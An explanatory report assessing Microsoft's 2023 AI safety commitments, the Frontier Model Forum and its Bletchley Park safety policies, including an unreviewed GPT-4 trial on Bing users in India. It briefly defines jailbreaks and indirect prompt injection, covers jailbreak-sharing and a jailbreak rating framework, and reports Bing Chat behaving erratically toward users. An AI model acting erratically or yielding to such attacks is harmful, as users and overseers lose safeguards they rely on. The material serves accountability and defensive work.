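# Microsoft's 2023 AI safety commitments: the White House pledges, the Frontier Model Forum and the Bletchley Park summit

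## What Microsoft promised in July 2023

Between July and November 2023, Microsoft made a series of public promises about the safety of its artificial intelligence. It signed voluntary commitments at the White House, published further pledges of its own, launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum with three other companies, and set out its safety policies for an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, was its public voice on AI regulation throughout. He and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, where senior managers settle difficult questions about AI, according to the policies Microsoft (2023) prepared for the summit.

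The White House pledges came first. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the Biden administration wanted commitments in place while it drafted an executive order and worked on legislation. In May the president and vice president had summoned the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Months of negotiation over the wording followed. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, quoted Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, calling the result "a bridge to where we need to go". Seven companies signed on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

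### The eight White House commitments

The full text has almost the same title as the fact sheet: the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). In plain words, each company promised to:

1. test new models by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses, and use outside experts as well as its own staff;
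2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal employees (whoever copies the weights has the model);
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give people a way to tell whether audio or images came from AI, through watermarks or a record of origin attached to the file;
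6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The red-teaming commitment is the most specific. The companies agreed to look at whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, whether it helps with cyberattacks, whether it can control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it is biased. The eighth commitment hardly restrains the companies, since all seven were already building advanced AI.

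The scope clause matters more than any single item on the list. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as that frontier. Five of the eight commitments carry this limit: red teaming, security of model weights, rewards for finding flaws, labelling and public reports. When the companies signed, those five applied to no released model.

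The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and every leading model since has exceeded it. If it means the day of each new release, these commitments never apply to a company that trails the leader. Microsoft had signed the July wording, but the administration changed the test in September 2023, when it announced a second round of signatures in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the new wording compared a model with the signing company's own best model.

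That wording suited Microsoft's position in 2023, intentionally or not. The company relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, sold access to them through its Azure cloud service, and built them into products such as Bing Chat.

### Microsoft's fourteen points

Microsoft (2023) restated the commitments in its own terms and added to them in *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, a paper dated 19 July. The paper has 14 points in three groups: building safe systems, securing highly capable models, and earning trust.

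The safety group begins with red teaming. For high-risk systems, Microsoft promised testing by people "independent of the product teams", who could still be Microsoft employees. The strictest testing pledge in the paper covered any new, highly capable model that Microsoft might train itself in future. One or more outside experts would test the model before release, including for dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft would share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders" as it judged appropriate. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to the results that OpenAI made available.

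Microsoft said that before training any highly capable model, it would write a safety plan setting out the safeguards it would use during training. It did not promise to publish the plan or show it to a regulator.

"Safety brakes" are for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electrical grid or a water system. Microsoft promised that any such AI system it builds around a highly capable model would be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it misbehaved. In June, Smith (2023) had compared safety brakes, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, with the brakes on elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. But Smith was describing a law under which government would decide which systems needed brakes, require operators to test those systems regularly, and allow them to run only in licensed data centres. The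 July pledge is much narrower because it covers only systems that Microsoft itself builds.

The safety group ends with three more commitments. Microsoft would join a "focused forum" of leading developers to work on evaluation standards. It would attach signed data about origin to images from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and it expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023. It would also implement the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, on finding, measuring and managing AI risks. Microsoft promised to attest in customer contracts that it was aligned with the framework, so that customers could hold it to that commitment.

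The security group begins with a long list of cybersecurity practices. Microsoft promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", keep an internal inventory of its AI systems, and monitor for theft by insiders and outsiders. It also promised to take part in an "approved" exchange of information about threats to highly capable models, which would require someone to set up and approve such an exchange.

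Licensing gets the most space of anything in the paper. Microsoft wanted a new regulator, and a threshold set by a model's capability or by the computing power used to train it, so that the rules would catch only the few most advanced models. (It thought a capability threshold would last longer.) Above the threshold, a developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
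- put it through internal and external testing at several checkpoints before release;
- limit its deployment according to the risk found, and monitor it afterwards.

Microsoft argued that a regulator could not enforce this by watching only developers, so the operators of AI data centres would need licences too. They would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Microsoft also raised the option of having operators report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

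An obvious objection was that Microsoft, a large operator of data centres and OpenAI's main partner, could afford to comply with the rules it was proposing better than most companies could. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared the cost of compliance would push out everyone except the leaders. A high threshold partly addresses this concern, since most small developers would fall below it, but it doesn't help a new company that wants to compete at the top.

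The know-your-customer pledge is modeled on banking rules that require institutions to verify who their customers are, build a risk profile of each, and watch transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft called its version KY3C, for "know your cloud, customers and content". Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud on which the models run. In sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. The public would be able to identify AI-generated content by its labels. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the customer data.

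In the trust group, Microsoft promised to keep telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and to document what its systems can and cannot do. It would spend more on giving academics access to its models, though it named no sum. It would work with the National Science Foundation to explore joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a planned public facility to give researchers computing power and data for AI work. It would publish a transparency report every year. It would also support a national registry of high-risk AI systems. This would be a federal government website where anyone could read, in non-technical language, what a system does, where it is in use and what its operators have done to make it safe. Microsoft modeled the idea on the city of Amsterdam's register of algorithms and offered to help write the template.

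### Which pledges went beyond the White House list

Microsoft distinguished the White House commitments from its own additional promises in a chart and in Smith's Microsoft blog post of 21 July, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. Smith wrote that the company endorsed all the White House commitments and was "independently committing to several others", naming the research pilot, the registry, the NIST framework and security practices suited to AI. O'Brien and Miller reported the licensing pledge as another addition, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) listed know-your-customer rules among the further measures Smith supported. When its first transparency report came out, Microsoft described that too as a step "beyond" the White House commitments. These additions total seven, although Microsoft (2023)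 gave the number as six in a headline publicising the pledges on its news site on 27 July.

Microsoft's additional pledges partly overlap with the White House commitments. The White House text already gives the NIST framework as an example of a standard the companies might adopt together, includes investment in cybersecurity, and mentions transparency reports. Some of the additions also predated July. Smith had written in June that Microsoft "has committed" to both the framework and an annual report, and the company had put forward its framework commitments in a May white paper, which it presented partly as a response to that month's White House meeting. Licensing, know-your-customer rules and the registry clearly go further than anything the White House asked for, but they are also the pledges that depend most on parties other than Microsoft.

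### The criticism, and a way to sort the promises

In his post, Smith wrote that the commitments would help ensure that "the promise of AI stays ahead of its risks", and he praised the president for bringing the industry together to "hammer out concrete steps".

Critics doubted that the pledges were "concrete". Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no metrics or benchmarks for judging whether a company had met its pledges, and reported that the White House could give no timeline for checking. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, complained that many of the promises were vague and that the companies were already doing much of what they had agreed to. I think the more damaging criticism is in Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), which pointed out that the companies never said how the results of red teaming would affect the decision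 to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming in its tests, release the model anyway and still keep its pledge.

White House officials conceded to Diamond that some companies already did some of these things and that nothing would enforce the pledges, but they argued that the package would raise standards overall. Diamond noted one real change, that the seven companies had never before all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Another official said in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* that some of the commitments would change the companies' status quo. On enforcement, the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) to use "every lever" the government had, and added that legislation was still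 necessary.

The criticism that the pledges lacked standards for measuring compliance has held up best. When Wang and colleagues graded the companies two years later, they found no criteria in the White House text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. They recommend that any future commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Most of Microsoft's 14 points don't specify that evidence, but a reader can infer it from the verb in each point.

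In some points, Microsoft promised to do something that anyone can check. It said it "will release an annual transparency report" on how its governance systems work and are developing, with case studies. Missing a year would break the promise. Publishing a report that described policies but left out performance would partly break it, because Microsoft listed performance among the subjects. The image labels and the NIST clause in contracts are promises of the same type. So is the safety plan, except that outsiders cannot check a plan that Microsoft keeps private.

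In other points, Microsoft promised to continue an existing practice. For example, it "will continue to test its AI systems prior to release". One good test is little evidence that Microsoft has kept this promise. Showing that it has would take a record across many releases of who tested each high-risk product, when, and what they found. A single high-risk launch without red teaming would count against the company. Outsiders seldom see such a record, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep a commitment without publishing anything to show it, so the lack of a published record is weak evidence of a breach. Microsoft could also keep this promise without changing anything, which is the critics' point about existing practice.

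The remaining type of pledge is to support something that only government can create. Microsoft "will support the development of a licensing regime", but only Congress can pass one, so the absence of a licensing law isn't evidence that Microsoft broke its word. We can judge that from its testimony, its written submissions and, above all, the position its lobbyists take on actual bills. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, in which Smith discussed a Senate proposal by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley and backed safety brakes and know-your-customer duties, is the right sort of evidence, though such statements are easy to make. A bill that would impose real licensing costs on Microsoft would be a better test, and lobbying against its licensing provisions would be strong evidence that Microsoft had not kept its word. The know-your-customer and registry pledges can be judged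 the same way. The research pilot pledge is even easier to meet, because Microsoft promised only to "explore" taking part, and a few serious meetings with the National Science Foundation would satisfy that.

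## Checking what the Frontier Model Forum has delivered

Microsoft's promise to join a "focused forum" was more detailed than most of its 14 points. Microsoft said it, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI would work with the White House and other federal agencies to find or create such a forum. The forum would recommend standards for evaluating AI safety and security and for reducing large-scale risks. The standards would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". At the end of 2023, the four companies would update the White House on their progress and plans.

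The sensible reading of the phrase about third parties is that an outsider could check whether a company's conduct met the standard. That is a demanding test, and even good general advice would fail it. But only the update had a deadline, so slow work on the standards doesn't by itself break the promise.

### Founding, members and governance

The same four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, a week after the date on Microsoft's paper. In a joint statement, which Anthropic (2023) posted, they said it would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. They planned to begin with "a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks". They also promised secure ways to share information about risks and an advisory board of people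 with varied backgrounds. Smith called the Forum "a vital step to bring the tech sector together" and said companies had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excluded every model on the market, including their own. The Forum later adopted a more workable definition. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

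The Frontier Model Forum also changed its membership rule. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must now be able to "develop or deploy at scale" such models, where the earlier rule had "and" instead of "or". The change matters for Microsoft, which in 2023 mostly deployed models that OpenAI had developed.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations. Member companies fund it through fees. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, small sums for companies of this size. Chris Meserole has been executive director since October 2023, and a board of company representatives oversees the Forum's work. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, holds the company's seat. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, and the Forum still had only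 six members when Meserole testified to Congress in June 2026.

The advisory board seems never to have appeared. Meserole wrote in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023) that the Forum would announce it in 2024. In the 2024 version of *Our mission*, the Forum still promised a global board with members from universities and civil society, but the current version doesn't mention one. As far as the public record shows, everyone on the Forum's governing board works for a company that the Forum's standards are supposed to cover.

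### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has done more to fund outside research than its small budget suggests, because the AI Safety Fund has its own donors. The fund began in late 2023 with $10 million and now totals $12 million. The four founding companies contributed, as did Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum's annual report doesn't break down contributions by donor, so Microsoft's share is unknown.

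In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In November 2025, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11, for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

With one grant, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, which use text and images, measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Companies, regulators and academics can all get the questions, so two groups could test the same Microsoft model and compare results. The test has no pass mark, so a standard would also need to include the score that should delay a release or trigger extra safeguards.

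A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. The prompts' release depends on a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

The fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute ran it at first, but announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies that build the models now oversee the organisation that chooses the grantees. The fund needed a new manager, but the Forum could have looked for another one outside the industry.

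### Reports on safety frameworks

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The technical reports are about frontier AI frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual steps. A company identifies the main risks, then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards. It tests its models against those thresholds and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. The Forum noted that all its members, which include Microsoft, had published a framework covering advanced cyber threats.

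Much of this advice is tentative. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds reports a growing consensus on when a model's biological abilities become worrying. Even so, the Forum says only in its summary that a model past that point "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", so a company whose model passed the threshold could do nothing without contradicting the advice.

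The Forum lists its briefs and reports without saying which companies drafted them, so readers can't separate Microsoft's work from that of the other members.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to exchange information too sensitive to publish. It covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
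- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, with details of the attackers and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating autonomously.

The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could help either a researcher or an attacker. The update did not give the number of exchanges, name the companies that had sent or received anything, or describe any problem that a company had fixed as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the members that signed the agreement have shared information, or how often.

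The press has reported one specific use of the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of theirs. Bloomberg mentioned Microsoft only as a co-founder. Meserole told Congress that all six members had joined the agreement, so Microsoft is a party to it, but there is no public evidence of what Microsoft has contributed.

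Governments are not part of the agreement, although the founders had promised channels that would include them. The Forum planned to try sharing information with other AI companies first and to set up further channels, including with governments, "as needed". Microsoft separately promised to join an "approved" exchange of threat information, and its July paper described a need for exchange between the private and public sectors, but the Forum has set up exchange only among companies.

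### Is the Forum a lobby?

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to need the companies' expertise, and thought lawmakers were responsible for guarding against undue influence. The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying".

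The Forum's public comments mostly support that claim. Between September 2024 and March 2026, it submitted four to US standards and AI safety bodies on technical questions such as misuse risks and testing. The most recent was on the security of AI agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Forum argued that safeguards inside a model are not enough to stop indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. If anything, that argument implies that the Forum's members should do more. The Forum's March 2025 comment on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan was closer to general policy.

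The testimony is harder to classify. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee on 4 June that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", and he endorsed no bill. But he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones. He wanted clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to disclose information they volunteer. He also argued that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without action against adversarial distillation. There are good security reasons for all of this, but it would also suit the Forum's members, whose products are copied through distillation. Google had its own witness on the four-person panel, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape*.

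This was lobbying by Fagan's definition. US law defines lobbying more narrowly, exempting testimony to congressional committees and replies to official requests for comment. The Forum's claim is therefore defensible, but it doesn't cover Microsoft's own lobbyists. If the Forum takes no position on legislation, it also can't help Microsoft keep its promise to support licensing.

### How much an outsider can check

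The Forum's newest work comes closest to what Microsoft promised. In November 2026, it published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a system for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to use, and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system with CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity framework, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme, Glasswing.

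The Forum will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which is the right test for a standard that third parties are supposed to apply. It is also taking public comments until 21 December. Still, a rating doesn't oblige a company to fix anything. Crampton said the system "lays important groundwork", but she didn't mention any contribution by Microsoft, whereas Amazon and Google DeepMind mentioned their own contributions in their statements.

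Outsiders have also checked the members' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wang and colleagues also had to write their own questions to grade the White House commitments. If the Forum had produced clear standards, they would have been an obvious starting point for the framework researchers.

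A formal standard for managing frontier AI risks may eventually do this job. In June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited government, academia and civil society to help write one. ANSI accredits the committee in charge of the project. Meserole endorsed the work and agreed to moderate a July panel about it, with a Microsoft expert among the speakers. A finished standard with testable requirements would be strong evidence that the companies had kept their promise, but the invitation came almost three years after they made it.

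The jailbreak collections and the guidance on dangerous prompts are still available only to members, which is reasonable because publishing them could help attackers. For the same reason, the Forum's proposal for reporting biological tests separates results for the public, results for trusted experts, and results that stay private. Independent assessment would require companies to let outside assessors into the trusted group.

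In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that these three of the Forum's four founders planned a new standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) said the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The four companies promised something close to this in 2023. 李's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, said the new body would have more power to enforce its standards than the Forum. But one person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that such organisations solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public concern. Neither Stan nor 李 named Microsoft as a partner in the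 plan.

The update that the companies owed the White House at the end of 2023 does not appear in the Forum's public records. In its review of that year, dated 21 December, the Forum said it was still "establishing workstreams" on best practices and standards, and didn't mention a report to the White House. Its list of publications doesn't include one either. By then it had published one brief, on the meaning of red teaming. It did join a government consortium on AI safety standards in February 2024 (*FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*), which fits the promise to work with federal agencies. The companies never said they would make the update public, and they may have sent it privately, so its absence is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline. Microsoft could settle the question by releasing a copy.

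## Reading the safety policies Microsoft published for Bletchley Park

In September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Microsoft now had to explain how it already decided whether a model was safe to release, whereas in July it had mostly described what it would do.

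### What the British government asked for

The request covered nine areas. Six overlapped with what companies had promised at the White House: testing and red teaming, sharing information about models, security, handling reports of vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, and research on risks. The other three were preventing misuse, controlling what goes into training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

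Capability scaling is the most demanding of the nine. It means deciding in advance what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), guidance that came out on the same day as the companies' policies, set out the steps:

- The company sets risk thresholds, such as a level of help with cyberattacks that no released model should provide. It defines each one so precisely that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it.
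- It commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, then checks how much risk remains once they are in place.
- It prepares to pause development or release if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
- It tells the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release.

The guidance listed possible policies, and the government said it wasn't mandating any combination of them. It also conceded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for preset tests to catch every risk reliably. Since the guidance and the companies' policies appeared together, the companies may not have seen all this detail when they wrote their answers.

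### What Microsoft answered

Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI in its answer on capability scaling. It asked readers to consider the two companies' answers together and referred them to OpenAI's "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which OpenAI hadn't finished.

Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds. When a model reached one, the companies would review it before its first release or its use in a product. But Microsoft didn't publish the thresholds or name the capabilities they covered, so outsiders couldn't tell which models needed a review. The review was the only consequence Microsoft attached to reaching a threshold. Its answer on capability scaling tied no particular safeguard to any threshold and didn't mention pausing.

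The two companies carried out these reviews through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes Microsoft said dated from 2021. Staff prepared files for the Board recording how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", evaluation by third parties. The Board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft didn't say who sat on the Board, how it reached decisions, or whether it had ever rejected a model.

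Microsoft then ran its own second review, on the finished product. This makes sense because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks, and testers can measure whether they work. The Responsible AI Council, which Smith co-chaired, oversaw both reviews. Microsoft also repeated its support for licensing, now in a "globally coordinated" form. Under this proposal, regulators would regularly assess how licensed companies identified and managed risk, which would have given the process an outside check.

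Microsoft was more specific in other areas. It had launched a bounty programme in October that paid up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features, and had given grants to 125 academic projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries. Bing Image Creator had begun labelling its images automatically. Microsoft already had established security and research practices to describe, whereas capability scaling was new to almost everyone.

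### How Bing Chat went through the reviews

Microsoft illustrated the process with Bing Chat, its search chatbot, which ran on several Microsoft and OpenAI technologies, including GPT-4. At the model level, Microsoft and OpenAI red teamed GPT-4 together, and the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it.

Microsoft's own teams then attacked the chatbot itself over several rounds before a limited preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, looking for harm that could occur without malicious intent. To measure how common the problems were, Microsoft next developed metrics for jailbreaks, harmful content and "ungrounded" answers. It partly automated the measurements so that it could repeat them whenever the product changed. An answer is ungrounded if the source material doesn't support it, even if the answer is true.

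To reduce the risks it found, Microsoft released the chatbot gradually, linked answers to their sources, filtered harmful output, and gave the model standing instructions about how to behave. It also limited the number of exchanges in a conversation to stop the chatbot from drifting.

Microsoft's summary of the launch omits why it introduced that limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had capped conversations at five turns after the preview began, because long ones had made the chatbot behave erratically. So the reviews before release either missed the problem or underestimated it, and users found it within weeks. Microsoft could fairly reply that this is why it releases products gradually. Still, its example describes the kinds of checks it made but gives no test results or passing score for Bing Chat, so readers can't tell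 what would have delayed the launch.

### How outsiders graded the policies

The most systematic assessment came within days from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers in AI safety, governance and forecasting. They compared the six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the British guidance, giving two points if a policy met a practice, one if it might have, and none if it did not. At least two people checked every score.

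| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Microsoft earned a C on the group's scale. The reviewers called its security controls excellent, although they wanted stronger protection for model weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access. Microsoft lost most of its points on capability scaling, because it had simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. OpenAI lost points for the same gap, and only Anthropic had published a scaling policy.

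Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described their work as a rapid review. A one-point lead over OpenAI means very little when the scorers had to judge whether a vague sentence "maybe" met a practice. They also graded what companies had written, so a company could gain marks for a process it described well but didn't follow.

A second grading was harsher on all six companies. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares judged that no company's policy came close to adequate. He and a colleague, Matthew Gray, both ranked Microsoft fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Soares thought Microsoft almost or only just paid lip service to the right priorities, perhaps because of its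 ties to OpenAI.

Gray's main complaint was that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes. Gray was wrong about biology, because Microsoft had written that the outside testing it promised in July would cover biosecurity. But that was one sentence about models Microsoft might build later, and Gray was right that the paper focused far more on ordinary security. Gray also argued that a meaningful evaluation would have to look at the companies' track records, and Microsoft's already included a failure that neither set of graders mentioned.

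### The India test

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. The test became public when Roose (2024) reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, in The New York Times. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began the test without the Board's approval. He said the Board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

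Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he reversed the denial and said Bing "did run a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Shaw confirmed that the Board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said the Board approved it later.

Windows Central dated a public test of Bing Chat in India to November 2022 and found complaints users posted at the time. This was probably the same trial. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the test at first, and said Microsoft's own transparency principle required it to share at least such basic information.

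Madhyamam's later report, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), summarised a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. If so, Microsoft did more than forget a step in the process. Shaw's published statements don't address whether OpenAI advised against the test.

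By Microsoft's account, the joint review process had existed since 2021, so it should have covered a trial in 2022. The Board itself may have taken shape later, since Shaw said that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release in early 2023. Microsoft could have argued that a small trial fell below the threshold for review, but nobody outside the two companies could have checked this because the thresholds were secret. The mistaken denial also suggests that no review took place, since a review would have left a file recording which model was going to which users, and Microsoft's spokesman evidently didn't have one to consult.

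The Board could review only what executives brought to it, and OpenAI's directors seem to have had the same problem. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them about the deployment in India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes that deployment as one of the red flags behind the directors' brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023.

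More allegations emerged when Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reported a deposition in which Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the Board's review. Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Musk's lawyer contended OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The lawyer's contention is one side's claim in a lawsuit and concerns OpenAI's conduct more than Microsoft's.

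The Indian trial took place before July 2023, so it did not break the promises Microsoft made that summer, but it undercuts the assurance Microsoft gave for Bletchley. The company told the British government that it had put GPT-4 through the Board's review. That was true of the 2023 release, but Microsoft left out that an early version had reached users first.

### Government testing

A government tester could catch problems that a company's own board misses, if the company shares the model. The day before the policies came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new types of AI. On the second day of the summit, Microsoft and other companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and gave governments no power to block a launch.

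Microsoft welcomed Britain's work on safety testing in *Progress with our AI commitments*, a post it published before the summit. The post contained no promise to submit a model and didn't name the people who would represent the company at Bletchley.

### The thresholds Microsoft published later

Microsoft made its own capability thresholds public in February 2025 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which grew out of further voluntary commitments that it and 15 other AI developers had made in May 2024. The framework tracks three capabilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks; and completing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. Each has four risk levels. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but one rated high or critical needs further review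 and safeguards.

| Capability | High risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Meaningfully helps an expert create a novel threat, or someone with a general science education create a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
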